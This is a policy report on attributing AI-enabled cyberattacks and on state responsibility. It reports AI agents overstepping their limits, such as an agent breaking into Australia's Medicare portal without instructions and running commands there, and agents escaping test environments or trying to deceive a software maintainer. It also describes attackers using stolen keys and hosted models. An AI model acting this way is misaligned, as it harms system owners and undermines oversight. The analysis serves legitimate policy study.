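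### Stolen accounts and keys

A program usually reaches a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. A thief who copies the key can use the model in the customer's name. Anthropic notes that this gives the thief free computing power and helps hide the thief's identity, because the host's logs link the activity to the key's owner.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month. The hacktivist had written a program that searched published software for exposed keys, checked which ones worked and switched between them, so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' normal use. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one political campaign platform.

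Using a stolen key hides an attacker's name but not their instructions to the model. In this case, Anthropic could still tell that the attacker was one person who spoke French, and what they were after. Investigators can also ask the key's owner where the key was exposed and whether the owner's systems show an intrusion. A government that acts on the account name alone could wrongly accuse the key's owner of the attack. A state could cause this mistake deliberately by using a key stolen from a company in a rival country.

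Sometimes the account holder is an intermediary. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. One of those customers, probably someone affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a person. If Anthropic is right, its logs contained the request, but only the intermediary could have known for sure which customer made it. A foreign government would then need records from companies in two countries, one of which might have good reason to refuse.

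### Open-weight models

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, no hosting company sees the prompts, and the attacker can delete the records. If the attacker rents servers, the cloud company knows who paid for them but usually doesn't know what the attacker asked the model to do. Download records are little use either, because a popular model has a huge number of downloads and people can pass copies on.

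A foreign government therefore has to seize the machines, which requires the help of the state where they are, or spy on their owner. If it can do neither, it has to rely on the attacker being careless. The ChatGPT user in the Takaichi case mentioned that the wider operation ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. OpenAI learned of this only because the user also did paperwork with ChatGPT.

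Provider logs help investigators only when attackers use hosted models. One reason attackers might prefer them is that the best hosted models are more capable than open-weight models, but that lead is short. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

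By these estimates, open-weight models could reach the level of September 2025's Claude between January and April 2026. A group that wanted to repeat the GTG-1002 campaign today could probably do so without any American company seeing its prompts. It would need expensive hardware and its own framework, but a state could afford both. The estimates are only a rough guide, because a model that matches Claude on tests may be less reliable over a long operation.

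Attackers have been slower to leave hosted models than this suggests. Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including the use of Claude by a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, against Ukrainian and European governments. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a team of Russian state hackers. In all the report's hacking cases, the attackers used models below Anthropic's most capable class, so they weren't getting the full benefit of the company's lead.

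Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have had good reason to build its own system, and that GTG-1002 must have wanted Anthropic to see it. Convenience seems a simpler explanation, since Claude Code was ready to use and very good at programming. The Russian group apparently made the same choice without any obvious wish for publicity.

The published cases include only attackers that a provider caught. Careful groups may have already moved to private machines, which a provider's report would not show. Providers will probably keep catching criminals and careless spies for years, but their ability to detect the most capable states could decline much sooner. For any particular hacking ability, an attacker may have to rely on somebody else's servers for only four to seven months.

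### Stolen weights

Stolen weights cause the same problem as open ones, except that fewer people have a copy. If investigators recognise an unpublished model in an attack, the suspects are the developer, anyone the developer gave access to, and anyone who stole the weights or got them from a thief. That list is much shorter than for an open-weight model, but if investigators don't know the weights were stolen, all the evidence points to the developer.

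An AI lab might not know for a long time that its model has been stolen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarises a meeting of about fifty experts, warns that security at many AI labs is closer to that of a university or start-up than to that of an organisation guarding a sensitive technology. The participants worried about undetected break-ins and about stolen models reaching groups that couldn't train such models themselves.

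The developer's security records are the best evidence of a theft. They may show which account copied the model weights, when, and where the weights went. A foreign government would normally have to wait for the developer or its home state to tell it about the theft, but the developer might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and the state might do so to protect an investigation. If the thief sells the weights, investigators who find the thief still have to identify the buyer who later uses them in an attack.

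### When nobody gave the order

When a model acts without instructions, as in the Medicare break-in, investigators have to establish that nobody ordered the action. Proving this is harder than proving that somebody did, especially when the operator holds most of the evidence.

An incomplete log might be missing the order to hack, and even a complete log can be ambiguous. Without ever mentioning hacking, an operator might set a task that the agent can hardly finish without it, or train the model beforehand to ignore access controls. Investigators should also ask what happened to the data the agent took. An operator who claims not to have intended the hacking is more believable if they never looked at the data than if they filed it for later use.

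Investigators could also run the same model on the same task many times in a sealed environment. If it often tries to break in without instructions, the operator's claim not to have ordered the break-in becomes much more plausible. Finding no attempts may be only weak evidence that the operator lied, because the test can miss rare behavior. If the agent tries to break in once in every thousand runs, a test of 100 runs would find nothing about 90% of the time. The test also requires the exact model and settings, which a foreign government could get only from the operator or developer.

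### Who would be believed

Most of the public evidence on AI misuse comes from the companies that host the models. They have the logs, and they can investigate quickly without revealing a spy's identity. They also have some reason not to exaggerate, since announcing that their product helped hackers break into government agencies is embarrassing.

But a company may also gain from making an accusation. A report of an unprecedented AI attack advertises how capable the company's model is and can support its case for regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were using dubious studies to frighten the public and get open models banned, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Meta published open-weight models, so it had a stake too. The conflict of interest is clearer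 when Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are its competitors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese-linked activity in a debate about the company's own industry.

The companies may still be right, but for these reasons a company's accusation deserves less trust than an admission against its own interest, such as OpenAI's about the Medicare portal. Either would be more credible if an outside reviewer could read the logs.

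Intelligence services may be the only source of evidence when the model ran on private machines, since they can still intercept an order that no provider logged. But they rarely publish that evidence, and other governments know that they serve a state with its own interests.

China has made accusations similar to those it rejects. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of using 42 types of cyber weapon to hack the centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry said it had evidence but did not provide it (Fortune, 2025). A neutral country has little basis for believing or rejecting this accusation, apart from how much it generally trusts each government.

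The FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA met a similar response in September 2026 when they accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale by collecting their outputs. AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports that the agencies thought this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. Even if the government knew about the copying, it may not have directed it, and that difference matters for whether the state is legally answerable.

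An independent international body's findings might be more widely believed. In 2017, Microsoft called for such a body for cyberattacks and RAND researchers proposed a global consortium of technical experts with no governments as members, but governments have never set one up. Such a body would have no product to sell. It could publish its standard of proof, examine confidential logs without releasing them, and help states without a large intelligence service.

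The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows the promise and limits of the idea. In 2018, over Russia's objections, its members gave it the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. They set out their evidence in detail, but the finding came three years after the attacks, and Syria and Russia rejected it.

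An AI body would face the same resistance, and it would depend on companies and governments for evidence. Intelligence services would be reluctant to share their sources with foreign experts. China might also distrust a body that relied mainly on logs from American companies, unless Chinese hosts shared theirs on the same terms.

A narrower body that does no spying and only checks a host's or operator's logs when a state disputes them seems more realistic. It could have tested Anthropic's claim that GTG-1002's servers overlapped with those of earlier Chinese hackers, or OpenAI's claim that nobody told an agent to enter the Medicare portal. It could do very little when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, because the attacker may hold the only useful records.

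## When a state is answerable under international law

A government may know which AI model attacked it and who ran the model, but still have no claim against another state. Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the Articles in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but states and courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN count of 392 references to the Articles in 163 cases up to January 2016.

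Hacking doesn't automatically breach an international obligation. No general treaty bans states from spying on each other, and states disagree on whether merely entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty. France says it can, while Britain doubts that any such rule exists. Even if a US government agency had broken into the Medicare portal and copied its aggregate figures, Australia might have struggled to identify an obligation the agency had breached.

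### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Four of the Articles matter most for AI:

| Article | Whose conduct counts | If they exceed their orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as an army or an intelligence agency | Still the state's conduct |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | Still the state's conduct |
| 8 | Private persons acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Usually not the state's conduct |
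| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | Depends on what the state adopted |

Article 4 covers bodies that domestic law treats as part of the state and groups that depend completely on it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an emergency team that includes a private security company but has no autonomy from the government. Under Article 7, an organ that disobeys its orders still acts for the state if it acts in an official capacity, but an officer who hacks a bank for private profit is not acting for the state.

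Article 5 covers a private firm only if the law gives it governmental powers and it is using them at the time. A security company with a legal mandate to defend national networks might qualify, but a company that sells office software to the army would not. States have never agreed on exactly which powers count as governmental.

**Article 8** is the rule usually applied to hackers outside government. It attributes their acts to a state if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simplest case, because the state asked for the act. Direction means continuing guidance without explicit orders. Control is the most disputed, and two international courts have defined it differently.

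The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set the stricter test in 1986, in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The court held that the contras' abuses would count as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place, and that this support was not enough. The United States was still answerable for what its own agents had done, such as mining Nicaragua's harbours.

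The looser test comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 1999, in the case of a Bosnian Serb named Duško Tadić, the tribunal had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. It held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organised armed group, which means supporting the group and helping to coordinate or plan its activities, without having to direct each operation. In 2007 the ICJ refused to use this test for state responsibility, because it would make states answerable for too much.

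A government might pay an organised hacking group, supply it with AI agents and help plan its campaign, while the group itself decides to attack a particular hospital. The attack might be attributable to the state under the overall control test, but not under the effective control test. Chen and colleagues report that most courts and scholars favour effective control, and they think it is too early to say that cyberspace has its own, looser rule. The overall control test would also exclude many loose groups of hackers, because it applies only to organised groups.

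Giving a group funding, tools or shelter does not make a state responsible for its actions under either test. So even if Anthropic was right to call the hacking group GTG-1002 "state-sponsored", that does not establish that China is legally responsible for what the group did. The group's choice of targets suggests a motive but doesn't prove that the state instructed it. If the hackers were employees of a Chinese ministry doing their jobs, however, Article 4 would apply and nobody would need to prove control.

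Under Article 11, a state is answerable for others' conduct only if it acknowledges that conduct and accepts it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leader endorsed the occupation and the authorities kept it going. The ICJ treated the continued occupation as Iran's own act. A government that merely welcomes an AI attack on a rival has not accepted the attack as its own.

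### Three cases

Suppose a military cyber command orders an AI agent to copy files from a foreign defence ministry without changing anything, but the agent wipes a hospital's records on the same server. This is the easiest case to attribute because the command is a state organ, which makes its decision to deploy the agent the state's conduct. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* likewise argues that Article 4 applies whether a person or a machine carried out the individual action.

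The model treaty text in that paper could weaken this rule. It would excuse a state if its system had scored well on human control but then caused harm by acting outside its programmed limits. Under the existing Articles, conduct can be attributed to a state even if it exceeded the state's orders.

The UK AI Security Institute is a real, non-military example of a state organ whose AI agents took unsanctioned actions. Those actions would be fairly easy to attribute to Britain, but it would be harder to show that they breached international law. They did no known harm, and trying to deceive a software maintainer may not violate another state's rights.

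A contractor's agent is a harder case because the state's responsibility depends on the contractor's legal position. A security firm's agent might trace an intruder to a foreign server and, without instructions, destroy the server's data. If the law empowers the firm to defend national networks, Article 5 probably applies and the lack of instructions doesn't matter. If the firm is an ordinary supplier that the state told only to block attacks, Article 8 probably doesn't cover the destruction.

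The commission's commentary on Article 8 qualifies this by distinguishing acts incidental to the mission from acts that clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control of the operation, the destruction may still be attributable to the state even though the contractor ignored a particular instruction. A victim would therefore need the contract, the orders and the agent's logs, all of which may be held by the contractor and its government.

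A private company's agent that acts uninstructed abroad usually falls outside all four Articles. The company is not a state organ, and training a commercial model is not an exercise of governmental authority. Neither a government nor the company told the agent to break in. Unless the company's home state adopts the act afterwards, the act cannot be attributed to that state. The overall control test is not met either, because regulating a company or buying its products does not amount to planning its operations.

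Even if a government had commissioned the test, its instructions might not have covered the break-in. Attribution would be easier only if government staff ran the agent themselves.

### Due diligence

A state can also be answerable for its own failure to prevent harm. The victim then has to show that the state had a duty to take reasonable steps and didn't take them, but not that the company or hacker acted for the state.

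The classic case is *Trail Smelter*. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada damaged farms and forests in the US state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also ordered controls on the smelter.

The Trail Smelter case resembles AI incidents in that a private company's activity in one country hurt people in another. But Canada had agreed in advance to pay for the damage, and the smelter had been polluting for years, so nobody had to ask whether Canada could have known about it. An AI agent may break into a server and finish within an hour, perhaps before the state could have known.

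In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines it must have known were in its waters, although the court never established who had laid them. Two British warships struck the mines in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The court inferred Albania's knowledge from how closely it watched the channel. It said that control of territory doesn't by itself prove knowledge, but that a victim without access to the evidence may rely more on inference. A state harmed by AI could use the same approach without identifying the attacker.

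In 2001 the International Law Commission completed articles on preventing transboundary harm, which states have not turned into a treaty. The articles would require states to authorise lawful but hazardous activities in advance and assess their risks. They cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm and those with a low probability of causing disaster. But they apply only to harm through physical consequences, so they would fit an AI agent that caused a dam to flood a neighbouring country much better than one that copied a database.

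In practice, a due diligence claim raises three questions:

- **Knowledge:** Did the state know about the activity, or should it have known? The US government could hardly have stopped the attack on Hugging Face in time, since even OpenAI recognised its agents' role only after the attack had ended.
- **Foreseeability:** Could the state have expected harm of this kind? That would have been hard to prove before 2026. A state that hosts AI developers now has public evidence that agents can leave a test and enter other organisations' systems.
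- **Capacity:** What could the state reasonably have done? The United States could require American developers to isolate their tests. A state where somebody rents a server for an hour can do much less, and no state can recall an open-weight model.

The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a state can meet it and still fail to prevent the harm.

States disagree on whether they have a legal duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not do so, but listed this among its voluntary norms. The United States, Britain and Israel have said that they don't see enough state practice to establish a binding rule. France, Germany and Japan think the duty already applies. They disagree largely about whether an old rule about territory automatically covers a new technology, or whether states must first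 show that they accept it there.

Interests also matter, because states that host a lot of computing infrastructure would do most of the work and receive most of the complaints under a due diligence duty. A duty to know what passes through a country's networks could also encourage mass surveillance. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 handbook on international law and cyber operations, accepts a due diligence duty only for operations with serious adverse consequences for other states. Most of the independent experts behind it rejected a general duty to monitor networks.

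The European lawyers in Chen and colleagues think a state must at least stop a wrongful operation that is under way from its territory. This duty would do little about AI agents that finish before anyone notices them. To cover those agents, due diligence would also have to include prevention, which is more disputed.

### European and Chinese views on proof

The joint report reflects its authors' views, not those of their governments. Neither team accepts that a state must prove its innocence just because an attack came from its computers. Beyond that, they disagree on several points:

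| Question | Chinese team | European team |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden of proof outside court? | Generally the accusing state | The accuser should support its claim, but a formal burden of proof belongs in court |
| How strong must the evidence be before a state responds? | It must reach some threshold, though the threshold is unclear | The law sets no specific standard, and a state that gets it wrong may itself break the law |
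| Can a state rely on evidence it obtained illegally? | In principle, no | Yes, but it remains answerable for how it got the evidence |

*Corfu Channel* gives some support to the European view of illegally obtained evidence. Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and the ICJ condemned the operation but still relied on the mines that Britain found. The Chinese team argues that good faith should prevent a state from basing a public accusation on such evidence.

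The dispute matters a great deal for open-weight models, because another government may have to hack the attacker's machine to get any useful records. If that hacking was unlawful, the Chinese team's rule would protect the state behind the attack.

Their shared view that the accuser bears the burden of proof also disadvantages China. If an agent on an American server attacked a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government would need evidence from logs held by an American company. Under *Corfu Channel*, a court could draw inferences from China's lack of access, but China would still have to find facts to base them on.

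According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a state needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. They also report that no state has published a position that the law requires disclosing the evidence, though the Chinese team warns that secrecy makes mistakes more likely.

### Harm that nobody predicted

The military agent's deployment is attributable to the state, but the state's officials didn't intend to wipe the hospital records and may not have predicted the loss. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of intent, so whether the state is answerable for the damage depends on the obligation at issue.

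Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, acknowledges that most writers think a state must use force intentionally to breach the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Some would excuse a state that meant to attack one country but hit another, while others would require only an intention to use force somewhere.

Buchan argues that a state can violate the ban on force without intending to. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. China called it a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". This supports his view only weakly, because China didn't explicitly accuse the United States of violating the ban on force. Recent statements on cyber operations are stronger evidence. Australia and New Zealand, for example, count effects that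 a state intended or could reasonably have expected.

He replaces intent with causation, which has two parts. The first, factual causation, requires that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct. This is usually easy to establish. In the cyber command's case, the records would have survived if it hadn't deployed its agent. The test can fail when several states attack the same system and each attack alone would have caused the harm, because no single attack was then necessary.

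Legal causation limits how far responsibility extends. In *Trail Smelter*, the tribunal refused compensation for some business losses because they were too remote. Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the harm. In his example, a state whose surveillance drone crashes abroad in a storm is responsible if the storm was forecast, but not if it was a freak event.

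For AI, this means a state can't use its ignorance as an excuse. If it deploys a poorly tested agent, almost any resulting harm is foreseeable, since the state knew it couldn't predict the agent's behaviour. The same test applies if a third party tampers with the system. The state is still responsible if the attack exploited a known weakness, but might not be if the attack was unprecedented.

Test results show why foreseeability is difficult to judge for AI agents. In Anthropic's tests, agents broke in about once in 23,500 runs. If a government ran 10,000 agents once each at that rate, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 35%. With 100,000 agents, it would be nearly 99%. Officials could foresee that some agent would probably break in somewhere, but not which agent or where. Buchan's examples suggest that foreseeing the type of harm is enough.

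His test is therefore stricter than it first appears. He rejects holding states responsible for everything they cause, but if nobody can be reasonably confident about how advanced agents behave, his test would make states responsible for nearly everything those agents cause. A state could try to avoid responsibility by showing that it had tested the system to industry standards, but the result would then depend partly on standards that AI companies help to write.

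The argument also covers only force. In Buchan's view, merely entering a computer is not force, although deleting data can be if the effects are serious enough. He thinks breaching the separate rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs requires intent, so an accident would not breach it. Many of the 2026 break-ins would therefore breach neither rule, even if a state had run the agents.

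Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, reaches a similar conclusion about foreseeability and denies that AI creates a legal vacuum. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), some experts at a November 2025 workshop agreed that existing law is broadly sufficient and thought that AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind. Others replied that the technology is changing quickly and that there may soon be more attacks than states can handle.

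Those who find the law sufficient are mostly right about agents that states deploy. Marques writes about those agents, and the workshop was about military operations. Their arguments are much less useful to a victim of a private company's agent, because foreseeability can't make a state responsible for conduct that isn't attributable to it. The victim would have to argue instead that the state failed to exercise due diligence.

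### Does human rights law already require AI regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make a more ambitious claim. They argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. The precautionary principle is part of general international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm.
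2. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats, including threats from private companies.
3. Human rights bodies have applied precaution to the right to life, so a state may have to act before it is certain that a threat is real.
4. The duty also protects people abroad from dangerous activities on the state's territory.

Courts and other bodies have accepted parts of this. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked due diligence to precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights, says states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody dies.

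Precaution is the least secure step. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. Some lawyers also think it permits states to regulate under uncertainty but doesn't require them to. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge both disputes. If precaution only permits regulation, a government could use it to defend an AI law against a trade complaint, but it wouldn't require a reluctant government to pass one.

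The precedents also involve better-understood dangers. Everyone agrees that a reservoir can flood a town, even if nobody knows when. By contrast, Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree on whether AI poses an existential threat. In policing cases, the European Court has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues consider that test too narrow for threats to a whole society.

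In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do to Torres Strait islanders within 10 to 15 years. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, but it did find violations of the islanders' rights to home, family life and culture. The case shows that the committee will consider future threats, but it gives little support to claims about uncertain threats.

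Courts also disagree about whether a state's human rights duties extend to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause environmental harm elsewhere. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction that way in a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the regional treaties behind those courts, and China has never ratified the UN treaty. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law, but a victim would have trouble finding a court that could enforce it against either country.

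Critics of AI regulation also object that it would sacrifice likely benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who still accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good reason for a government to regulate AI, but it doesn't show that international law requires it to.

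Even if the duty exists, states have wide discretion over how to meet it. Risk assessments and a licensing system might be enough, and a court would probably hesitate to order a halt to development. A narrower duty would be easier to defend, because a state can foresee a threat to life without taking any position on human extinction if it knows that agents developed on its territory have escaped their test environments and that a similar agent could shut down a hospital.

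## Warning other states in time

A government needs much less evidence to warn another state than to accuse one. The owner of a vulnerable server first wants to know which server it is and how and when an intruder got in, and can find out later who was to blame. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, but the news took three months to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

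### The Medicare break-in by date

In November 2026 a senator's request led Katy Gallagher, Australia's Minister for Government Services, to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's timeline of those documents.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
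| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the server has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI bodies have heard | 92 |
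| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese announces the break-in | 97 |

It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, so some reports give that date.

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the national health statistics institute, it turned to the Medicare portal. It found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

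OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Australia couldn't immediately check this. WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Gallagher said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing. The government has since closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

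Of the 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and the last nine inside the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a public inbox.

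A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by less than a third. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions an Australian rule that gives firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If OpenAI had faced the same limit from 12 August, its warning would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 57 days after the break-in. OpenAI says it didn't know about the break-in until August. It found out through a review of its agents' behaviour, which began after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it a reason not to look, so the rule would also have to require companies to search their own records.

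The delay mattered even though the agent took nothing sensitive, because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until Services Australia fixed the server or took it offline.

### What a warning system has to settle

The government has since published the data the agent took. A rule that required a report only after serious harm would therefore have missed the case, although the agent had run its own instructions on a government server. Unauthorised access seems a better trigger for reporting than damage. The rule would still need to exclude most failed attempts, because agents can make so many. Agents sent the US Department of Education more than 200,000 requests in one day, and a separate warning about each would have made anything important hard to find.

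OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia has a security centre that works round the clock, but its staff checked that inbox once a day, so the email sat there for almost 36 hours. If Australia had published a single contact point for AI incidents and staffed it at all hours, it could have avoided that wait and probably most of the nine days. An email to one agency also doesn't warn other countries whose websites the same agents may have visited. Somebody has to pass the warning on, and it isn't obvious whether that should be the developer, its home state, the victim's government or an international body.

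A developer could meet a short deadline if the first notice didn't have to be complete. OpenAI could have written in August that one of its agents seemed to have run commands on the server on 19 June, and sent the details later. Early accounts also need correcting. When the Australian government announced the incident, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian bodies seemed "entirely normal", but OpenAI's fuller account was less reassuring.

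A warning should contain enough detail for the recipient to test it. Services Australia's staff could test OpenAI's claim about the flaw themselves, and they confirmed it four days after finding the email. They could also look for the agent's test file and, if the server's logs went back to June, check them for the agent's requests. OpenAI's claim that the agent had not touched patient records was harder to test, so Services Australia would also need the records of what the agent did.

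A company that reports an incident may also need some protection. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, a reasonable question about a break-in. But Australia's security agencies hadn't noticed the break-in, so OpenAI might have escaped any penalty by saying nothing. Suppose a company expects to pay $1 million if it reports an incident, and thinks it has a 10% chance of being found out if it doesn't. Staying silent is then cheaper unless the penalty for concealment is more than $10 million.

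Aviation offers a partial solution. US pilots who report an accidental rule violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports that its AI broke into a computer system without being told to, and still let the victim claim compensation.

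### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

States already have a duty to warn each other about two other dangers that cross borders, radiation and disease.

| | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state | An event that meets two of four criteria, or any case of four named diseases |
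| Who reports | The state with jurisdiction over the facility or activity | The state where the event happens |
| To whom | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
| Fixed penalty for silence | None | None |

The nuclear convention was a response to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off an alarm at a Swedish power station. States adopted the convention five months later.

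If a reactor leaks, its government must first report the nature, time and location of the accident. It then supplies what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, and any steps to protect people, and keeps this information up to date. The IAEA passes the warning on. Every party names a contact point that is available at all times, and must promptly answer requests for more information.

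The duty also covers accidents at private facilities. A state that reports one isn't accepting that the accident was its own act. This would suit AI well, since the United States could warn Australia about an OpenAI agent without conceding any responsibility.

The convention failed to produce a warning in 2017. Around the start of October, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from spent nuclear fuel. No state had reported a release, and none admitted to one when the IAEA asked. French experts used wind patterns to estimate that the source lay between the Volga and the Urals. In 2019 Olivier Masson and a large team concluded that it was probably the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia. Russia denied this. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a state could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

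Europe at least knew something had happened, because air filters could catch the evidence without Russia's help. Governments have no comparable way to detect a foreign AI agent, as the Medicare case showed. An AI convention that relied only on warnings from the developer's home state would therefore be easier to evade than the nuclear one.

The International Health Regulations use a more precise trigger. A state asks four questions about an outbreak:

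- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. That period starts only when the state has finished its assessment, which can take up to 48 hours in urgent cases. The WHO can therefore receive the warning three days after national authorities hear of an outbreak, and the total delay is longer if local officials don't tell them about it promptly.

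Covid-19 exposed this weakness. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the city's health commission and from online reports, not from a formal notification by China. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Also on 3 January, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. Such reprimands can make people afraid to tell their government about an outbreak, and a reporting deadline for governments doesn't help much then.

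The four questions would need little change for AI. The Medicare break-in did little damage, but it was the first known case of an AI agent getting into Australian government systems without permission, and the same agents could have entered systems in other countries. Those two yes answers would have qualified it for reporting. The test's weakness is that nearly every break-in by an agent in 2026 was unusual and could have happened in another country, so states would at first have to report almost all of them. They could raise the threshold once they knew which kinds of incident were common and harmless.

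The WHO's power to ask questions may be even more useful for AI. The WHO can take a report from a doctor, a journalist or another government and ask the state concerned to verify it. Outside researchers found the agents on DseWiki, and an international body with the same power could have asked the US government to verify their findings and expected a reply the next day.

### The channel between the United States and China

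The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is much less developed than either system. The US had proposed it before the summit in Washington, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the preparatory talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent thought China had recently become more worried about its own technology. He said Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

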